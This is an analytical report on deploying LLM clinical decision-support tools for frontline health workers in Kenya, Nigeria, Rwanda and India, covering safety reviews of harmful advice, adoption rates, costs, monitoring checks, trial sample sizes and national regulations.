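LLMs can word bad advice as well as they word good advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which Penda's clinicians had asked the first version of AI Consult for its most detailed type of answer. Physicians judged that 115 answers (7.8%) contained harmful advice, including 37 that raised a major safety concern. They rated the communication as at least adequate in all but 10 answers, so at least 105 of the harmful answers were acceptably worded, and a clinician could not have spotted them by their style.

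Some of the errors would be hard to imagine in an older tool. The LLM read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. A rule-based tool could also have too high an oxygen threshold, but it would then give every patient with that reading the same warning, and someone could correct the threshold.

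Even a careful check can miss such errors. Penda had earlier audited 100 answers from the same version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were really harmful, the chance of finding none among the 99 Penda could score would be about 3 in 10,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. That chance rises to about 8% if the audit would have caught only major safety concerns. Penda's reviewers may also have been more lenient, or the answers may have been different, since the later review covered only the most detailed type of answer.

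Workers do not reliably filter out bad advice. Of the 115 harmful answers in the safety review, clinicians adopted 25 fully and 42 partly, or 58% in all. Yet in 62% of all visits, they changed nothing in response to the LLM. The balance was still favourable by one measure, because the LLM's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

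Nigerian workers barely distinguished good advice from bad overall, but they did better with prescriptions, according to Abaluck and colleagues' figures for each category. They followed about 52% of the helpful drug recommendations and 35% of the unhelpful ones, compared with 48% and 45% for laboratory tests. The workers could order only a few basic tests and may have known less about when to use them.

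Workers' own reports are also a poor way to find errors. In the exit survey, 10 of 18 Nigerian workers agreed that the LLM's advice contained errors, but they had reported an error in only 0.5% of visits. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that workers may have reported so few because they had to write an explanation for each one. Extra data entry is an old problem that also discouraged use of earlier tools.

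Notes can also improve when care does not. The older trials gave some evidence that better process measures need not mean healthier patients. An LLM makes notes weaker evidence of care, because clinicians can copy its suggestions into them.

The model can also change after the evaluation. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that the first study of the automatic version used GPT-4o from August 2024. The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, but Agweyu and colleagues name a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so the model may have changed during the trial. They reasonably describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A newer model could be safer on average and still make errors that its predecessor did not. A rule-based tool changes only when someone edits its rules, so people can see what changed.

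Medical guidance changes too. Mathur and colleagues give the example of HIV treatment, which clinics once reserved for the sickest patients, those with a white-cell count below 200. As money and drugs became more plentiful, clinics raised the threshold to 350 so that treatment could start earlier. In a rule-based tool, someone would have to change one number. An LLM may have learned both thresholds from old and new documents, so its developers have to make sure it uses the current one.

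Finally, workers who rely on a tool may lose skills. None of the studies of frontline workers has shown this. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from AI Consult during the first study, but they still had the tool. To find out what they had learned, researchers would have to take it away and compare these clinicians with others who had never used it. Mathur and colleagues warned in 2020 that an AI system working on its own might improve diagnosis in the short term while giving health workers less chance to develop their own skills.

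### Are LLMs too different for the precedent to apply?

Many of the older tools failed partly because their designers had to decide in advance what a worker would enter, such as the identity number that Kenyan promoters could not always supply. An LLM doesn't need a fixed form, because it can read whatever the worker has written or a transcript of what she said. It can also cover far more conditions than anyone could write rules for, whereas Penda's own rule-based tool had covered only some common ones.

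Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited effect of rule-based tools to rigid logic, heavy data entry and weak integration with clinical work. AI Consult reduced all three by checking the notes clinicians were already writing, in the background. It cost a few cents per visit, and Penda designed it so that a newer model could replace the old one. OpenAI reports that its o3 model scored twice as high as the earlier GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of how well LLMs handle health questions.

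This is a good objection to any prediction that AI tools must fail because data-entry apps did. The Kenyan trial supports it, since the tool did not noticeably lengthen visits. But the objection is weaker for the other causes of failure.

Free text saves the worker from filling in boxes, but she still has to notice the important signs and record them in time. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the doctor's observations instead of the worker's, its drug recommendations did not clearly improve. Speech input could make recording easier, but ASHABot's transcription errors show that it can also change the question the worker asked.

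Software that runs in the background checks every visit, but clinicians may not respond to it. Penda's clinicians left many red alerts unresolved until managers began coaching and ranking staff. In the randomised trial, which added no incentives, clinicians fully followed the advice in about a fifth of red alerts.

A low price per answer also leaves most of the cost unchanged. If each of Rwanda's community health workers asked one question on each of 240 working days, the answers would cost about $63,000 a year at the price Rutunda and colleagues found. They estimate that checking those answers would cost more than $13 million. A ministry might decide to check only a small sample, but it would still have to pay for phones, training, supervision and drugs.

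OpenAI, which paid for the first study of the automatic version, wrote in 2025 that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". If that is right, better models will not solve the main problem. The remaining obstacles are those in the older record, such as poor fit with the work and a lack of support.

OpenAI's statement was probably truer of Penda's clinics than of the Nigerian ones, where more of the advice was poor. In the World Bank's version of the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority". That conclusion was reasonable given their results, but they tested an early-2025 tool in two private clinics, and a stronger model could change it.

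### From right advice to better care

A better model alone would improve care in only some of the visits where the right advice matters. Suppose there are 100 visits in which the right advice would change the patient's care, and the change requires a drug. If workers use the tool in 50 of those visits and follow its advice in a third of the 50, they follow it in about 17. If the drug is in stock 70% of the time, care improves in about 12.

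The result is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the three figures come from different settings and multiplying them assumes that they are independent. The 50% is the share of Ethiopian health extension workers who told Bogale and colleagues that they regularly used a non-AI tracking app. The one-third figure is close to the 34% of LLM recommendations that workers followed in Nigeria. The 70% is roughly the share of community workers who had not run out of an essential medicine, since Olaniran and colleagues found that 29% had.

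The next table changes one or two links at a time.

| Change | Tool in use | Advice followed | Drug in stock | Visits with better care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | One third | 70% | 12 |
| Drugs are always in stock | 50% | One third | 100% | 17 |
| Workers follow twice as much advice | 50% | Two thirds | 70% | 23 |
| The tool runs in every visit | 100% | One third | 70% | 23 |
| The tool runs in every visit and workers follow twice as much advice | 100% | Two thirds | 70% | 47 |

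The calculation already assumes that the tool gives the right advice whenever it is in use. If it were right only 80% of the time, care would improve in 9 visits instead of 12. A perfect model would recover the other 3 and prevent some harm from wrong advice, which the calculation leaves out. A better model would not keep tablets charged or drugs in stock, but it could raise the share of advice that workers follow if they had been ignoring it because it was vague, too long or often wrong. In Nigeria, 8 of 18 workers said the advice was too wordy.

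The 29% stock figure is particularly uncertain. Olaniran and colleagues counted workers who had been without a required medicine for at least a day, not the chance that a drug is missing at a given visit. In their more recent articles, from 2016 to 2021, the share was 49%. *Availability of antimalarial medicines and inventory management at the community level* reports that workers in one Rwandan district were out of a malaria drug on only about 3% of days in November 2021, although few of them kept records of shortages. Using 49% instead of 29% would lower the total from 12 visits to 9, and using 3% would raise it to 16.

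The links are unlikely to be independent, either. A worker may ignore advice because she doesn't have the drug, in which case the calculation counts the same obstacle twice. Health posts with good electricity and supervision probably also have better supplies. Suppose that half of the posts use the tool in 80% of visits and have the drug 90% of the time, while the other half use it in 20% of visits and have the drug 50% of the time. The averages are the same as before, but care would improve in 24 of every 100 visits at the better-supplied posts and in only 3 at the others. If workers everywhere then followed twice as much advice because the model was better, care would improve in another 24 of every 100 visits at the better-supplied posts and in another 3 at the others.

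## What should be checked before and during a deployment?

Before signing a contract, a ministry, funder or developer can check at a few health posts whether workers are likely to use an AI tool and be able to act on its advice. It can repeat the check once the tool is running. Such checks would probably have revealed several of the failures in earlier systems.

### Before launch

| Check | How to do it | A failure it might have prevented |
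|---|---|---|
| Which register does the tool replace? | Get a signed instruction naming the forms workers can stop filling in, and from what date | Ethiopian workers filled in the paper folder, then copied it into the tablet |
| May the worker act on the advice, and does she have the supplies? | Compare the 20 most common recommendations with her legal authority and recent stock records | A tool in rural Beijing recommended scans and drugs that the clinics did not have |
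| Who pays in year four? | List every recurring cost and who has agreed to pay it | Staff at a hospital in Cameroon stopped entering data when their allowance ran out |
| Who owns the data, and can the ministry change supplier? | Restore a full copy of the records on a server the supplier does not control | Anganwadi workers lost their records when the server for their app stopped |
| Does the tool work in the working language on a cheap phone? | Have workers ask their own questions aloud on the phones they will use | ASHABot's software turned a newborn's slow breathing into a "slow mother-in-law" |

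The signed instruction is only useful if district managers follow it. Someone should ask the people who receive the monthly totals whether they will accept them from the tool. Workers also need a backup for when the phone fails, such as a printed list of their patients that the clinic updates every month. A chatbot usually doesn't replace any register, so the ministry should count the time spent on it as extra work.

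If the worker can't act on a recommendation, the developer can change it to a referral, provided the receiving clinic can do more for the patient. Penda Health gave its LLM information about what its clinics could offer, which is an easy way to avoid useless advice. If most of the 20 recommendations fail the check, the ministry would probably do better to spend the money on drugs or change the prescribing rules first.

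A system's fourth year is a useful test because most studies end well before it. *The scale-up and sustainability of digital health interventions* (Ebenso, Namisango and colleagues, 2025) notes that reports from poorer countries are skewed towards pilots of 12 to 24 months. By year four, the first grant has often ended and the first phones need replacing.

The model may be a small part of a programme's costs. Suppose a programme has 1,000 workers. Phones cost $100 each and last three years, mobile data costs $2 a month per worker, and ten support staff earn $400 a month each. These three items cost about $105,000 a year. If each worker asks 20 questions a month at 0.44 US cents per answer, the price Rutunda and colleagues found for answers in Kinyarwanda, the answers add about $1,100 a year. A technology company that donated the model would therefore cover about 1% of the total cost.

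The ministry also needs a lawful way to pay. Peter's *From Pilot to Public Scale* reports that few health budgets have a line for digital tools, and that governments designed their purchasing rules for goods such as drugs, beds and vehicles. Peter advises a support programme for African health technology companies, and suggests that before approaching a ministry, developers prepare prices and contracts it could sign. This is good advice, but a government can also drop a tool it has the money to run, as India did with its Common Application Software.

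An LLM tool often has two suppliers, the firm that built the app and the company that runs the model. The ministry should be able to replace either. It can't assume that a replacement model will work, because one of the five models in Rutunda and colleagues' study was unusable in Kinyarwanda. Before launch, the developer can run the same test questions on a second model and have clinicians compare the two models' answers.

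Tests in the working language should use raw recordings, not corrected transcripts. Testers should also time the answers, test the tool without a signal and measure battery use. A day with 20 workers will reveal many faults, but it will not prove that the tool is safe. If reviewers find no dangerous answers in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Once workers are using it

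Consistent use can be measured by taking a random sample of visits confirmed by a clinic's register or by phoning households, then checking whether and when each visit was entered in the tool. The number of workers who log in is a poor measure. For a chatbot, the ministry could count the workers who asked a question of their own each month for at least a year. Such a count would have shown whether the ASHAs' use of ASHABot was fading after the 2024 trial.

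A single figure for how often workers follow the advice can mislead. In Nigeria, it would not have shown that workers could hardly tell good advice from bad. A manager who saw only that figure might have rewarded workers for following more advice, which would probably have led them to accept more bad advice too. To measure separately how often workers follow good and bad advice, a clinician can judge a random sample of recommendations without knowing what the worker did. Developers can also test workers with deliberately wrong advice, but only on invented patients.

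Someone should time whole visits before and after launch, and count any data entry left for the evening. Penda's two studies of its automatic tool differed on whether the tool made visits longer, so one measurement soon after launch may not be enough.

A clinician who saw the patient should do at least some of the review, because notes can improve without any improvement in care. Second examinations are expensive, so a district might manage only a few each week. Where no clinician is available, a supervisor can phone the family and ask factual questions, such as whether the worker counted the child's breaths.

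When the model changes, the developer should repeat a fixed set of test questions and compare the old and new answers one by one, since an average score can hide new errors. The set should include questions that depend on local knowledge, such as the shorthand "FGC" and the normal oxygen levels at Nairobi's altitude, both of which Penda's first version got wrong. The contract should require the developer to give notice of any change and to let the ministry keep the old version until the tests are finished. The developer should also repeat the tests when a new national guideline is issued.

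Finally, the ministry needs a stopping rule, written before launch so that nobody is tempted to explain away a bad result when setting it. Suppose clinicians check 200 randomly chosen answers each month, and the ministry pauses the tool if six or more raise a major safety concern. If the true rate of major concerns is 1%, the rule will pause the tool by chance in about one month in 60, or once in five years. If the rate rises to 4%, the rule will pause it in about four months out of five. The rule is less likely to catch smaller problems. Reviewers found major concerns in 2.5% of the detailed answers from Penda's first version, and at that rate the rule would pause the tool in only about four months out of ten.

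Any death that might be linked to the advice should lead to an immediate review, whatever the monthly count. The person who decides should not work for the developer or the funder. The rule should also cover what workers will use while the tool is off.

### How many patients does a trial need?

None of these checks shows whether patients recover more often. Researchers need a comparison group for that, usually a much larger one than a pilot can provide.

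Suppose treatment fails in 2.0% of patients under usual care, as in the Kenyan trial, and researchers hope that the tool will reduce this to 1.6%. That would be a fall of one fifth, or 4 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two failure rates, 0.018, and d is the difference between them, 0.004. The term p(1 − p) measures how much outcomes vary from patient to patient, and is 0.0177. The number 16 comes from two choices about error. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, which corresponds to 1.96 on the normal curve. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which corresponds to 0.84. Adding 1.96 and 0.84, squaring the sum and doubling the result gives 15.7, which rounds up to 16.

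The result is 0.283 divided by 0.000016, or about 17,700 patients per group. It is so large mainly because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. To detect a larger fall, from 2% to 1%, the researchers would need only about 2,400 patients per group.

These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. If each clinician treats 90 patients in the trial and the intracluster correlation is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89. The trial then needs about 33,400 patients per group, or 66,800 in total, treated by roughly 740 clinicians. The Kenyan trial had 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. With the same clustering, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 4,500 patients per group, close to the size of that trial.

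Adding more patients for the same few clinicians brings diminishing returns. With this correlation, a clinician's 90 patients give as much information as about 48 independent ones. Ten times as many patients would raise that only to about 90, and no number could raise it above 100. A pilot with ten clinicians in each group therefore can't give more information than 1,000 independent patients per group would, however long it runs.

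In a pilot with 500 patients in each group, we would expect 10 treatment failures without the tool and 8 with it. Even with exactly those results and no clustering, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.0 percentage points fewer failures to 1.2 points more, so the pilot could not show whether the tool helped or harmed patients. Funders should not ask for proof of better health from a study of this size, and developers should not claim to have it.

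A small pilot can still measure use, time per visit and large changes in what workers do. To detect a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% of visits, the size that Korom and colleagues' results imply, researchers need about 620 patients per group, or 1,180 with the same clustering. They would probably need somewhat more, because clinicians tend to differ more in their habits than in their patients' outcomes.

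Another option is to study sicker patients. If treatment fails in 10% of them and the tool reduces that to 8%, also a fall of one fifth, about 6,200 patients per group would be enough with the same clustering. But the result may not apply to the healthier majority. Several small programmes could also agree on one outcome and combine their data.

### What official guidance requires

The World Health Organization's 2019 guideline on digital interventions recommends decision support on mobile devices for tasks already within the health worker's scope of practice. It also recommends digital stock alerts only where the supply chain can respond, a condition that Uganda's mTrac did not meet when village volunteers began to report shortages. The guideline came out before LLMs reached clinics, so it does not cover persuasive wrong answers or models that change.

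WHO's later guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, covers more of those problems. In this guidance, which it lists under March 2025, WHO asks governments to require independent audits after release when a model is in large-scale use, and to publish the results by type of user. It also recommends that unapproved models for clinical decisions be used only in authorised trials, and that health workers learn to avoid automation bias, the habit of overlooking a machine's errors. But the recommendations on deployment do not specify how many visits an audit should cover or what result should end a deployment, and they do not mention the paper register.

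Among national rules, Rwanda's match the checks above most closely. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which took effect in December 2025, require developers to describe how the software affects workload, patient flow and alert fatigue. Developers can use time-and-motion studies as evidence. They must justify their sample size with a power calculation like the one above. They must also consider whether users will rely on the tool too much or too little, and plan quarterly reports on whether the model's performance is stable.

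How strictly Rwanda regulates a tool depends partly on how the developer describes it. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition goes into the highest category, IV. Software that only "informs" the management of the same condition goes into category II. This distinction makes more sense for a doctor who has other sources of information than for a community health worker who believes the tool over her own supervisor, as some ASHAs said they would. She may in practice treat the information as a diagnosis, so the regulator should consider who the user is as well as what the developer claims.

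In Rwanda, an approved tool stays registered for five years, but the developer must apply for an amendment when the algorithm changes. Depending on the change, Rwanda FDA may evaluate the tool again. The rule is sensible but hard to keep up with, because a new application can take nine months, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model. Software approved by a recognised foreign regulator can take a shorter route if the developer shows that it is relevant to public health in Rwanda. Approval abroad would not reveal problems like the poor light and slow connections that Google's researchers found in Thai clinics, so the regulator should use its right to ask for local data.

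Kenya has two sets of rules. The first, *The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (Kenya Gazette), forbids health workers and facilities from using a digital tool in care unless the government's Digital Health Agency has certified it. A certificate lasts two years. The supplier must report changes that affect security, functionality, reporting or data exchange, and the agency then re-audits the tool. A new LLM would presumably count as a change in functionality, but the regulations do not mention this case.

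These regulations cover data well. The agency is the custodian of all health data in Kenya, and a clinic or company that loses its right to use health data must send the agency a copy before deleting its own. That could protect workers from the kind of loss that followed the end of India's app. But the four criteria for a certificate are functionality, reporting, security and data exchange with other systems, and do not include benefit to patients. A certificate can be revoked for a breach of its conditions, a major security breach or failure to report a data breach, so harmful advice would count only if the conditions covered it. Judging by the fees, the testing is also likely to be limited. The supplier of a mobile health app pays 70,000 shillings (about US$530) for the application and the test together, which would not pay for even a small clinical study.

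Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board deals more directly with clinical evidence. The Star (2026) reported in April that the board had published a guideline requiring makers of medical software to prove it is safe and accurate before selling it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The guideline's status is uncertain, because in May *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) described the board as still drafting it.

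Two of the board's demands may be hard for LLM tools to meet. It wants developers to train their models on Kenyan data, but a small firm that rents a commercial LLM has very little control over how the model is trained. Testing the finished tool on Kenyan patients would address the same concern and be easier to verify. An official also told The Star that developers must store data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. A strict reading could rule out any tool that sends a clinician's notes to an AI company's servers abroad.

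India relies more on a general strategy. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) calls for strong evaluation, clear risk categories and continuous monitoring. According to News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026), the government launched the strategy with BODH, a platform that tests AI models on varied Indian health data without sharing the data. Testing on BODH could reveal that a model performs badly on Indian patients, but not whether an ASHA has time to consult the model or would notice a wrong answer.

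Regulators of medical products have little reason to ask who will replace the phones or whether the ministry will abolish a form, so the contract between the ministry, the funder and the supplier should cover both, along with the workers' pay. *Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers* (Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2025) studied AI tools in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria. Its recommendations include professional status, pay and training for the workers, and software that suits local conditions and existing digital systems.

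### The new funding programmes

Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026, may be the largest test of these checks. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow. According to GeekWire, the tools are meant to help with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and to give medical information in local languages.

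OpenAI's announcement, *Horizon 1000* (2026), puts the commitment at $50 million, while GeekWire reports it as "up to" that sum. This is at most $50,000 per clinic over about three years, and it includes technology and technical support as well as money. A clinic may therefore receive much less than $50,000 in cash for phones, repairs and staff.

OpenAI promises to learn openly and to measure success by "what meaningfully improves care for patients and the health workforce". This is the right aim, but the announcement specifies no outcome, comparison group or independent evaluator, and its only numerical target is the number of clinics reached. According to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, a report by the World Health Organization's European office says progress should be judged by how ready governance is rather than how fast AI is deployed.

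Horizon 1000 is one of the few programmes large enough to show whether patients benefit. The organisers could choose at random which 500 clinics receive the tools first, then phone 60 patients from each of the 1,000 clinics. They would have to make the calls before the other 500 clinics get the tools, because after that there would be no comparison group. On the assumptions used above, with clinics as the clusters, this sample would be just large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%. The calls would cost money and half of the clinics would have to wait, but a programme of this size will probably take years to reach them all anyway.

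Kenya's health ministry also plans to give community health promoters AI tools for data capture, triage and referral. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Moves to Put Artificial Intelligence in the Hands of Community Health* links the programme to Causal Foundry, a technology firm with Gates Foundation funding. Most promoters can refer sick patients but not treat them, so the ministry should first check whether clinics can treat the extra patients who will be referred when promoters use the tools.

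OpenAI's announcement does not say who will pay for Horizon 1000's tools after 2028. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that the programme began about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency. That closure showed how quickly a large donor can leave, which makes the funding question harder to put off. Before the first clinics start, Rwanda's health ministry could ask for a list of every cost that continues into 2029, the price of the model without donated credit, and a date by which the ministry must either budget for these costs or tell the clinics that the tools will stop.
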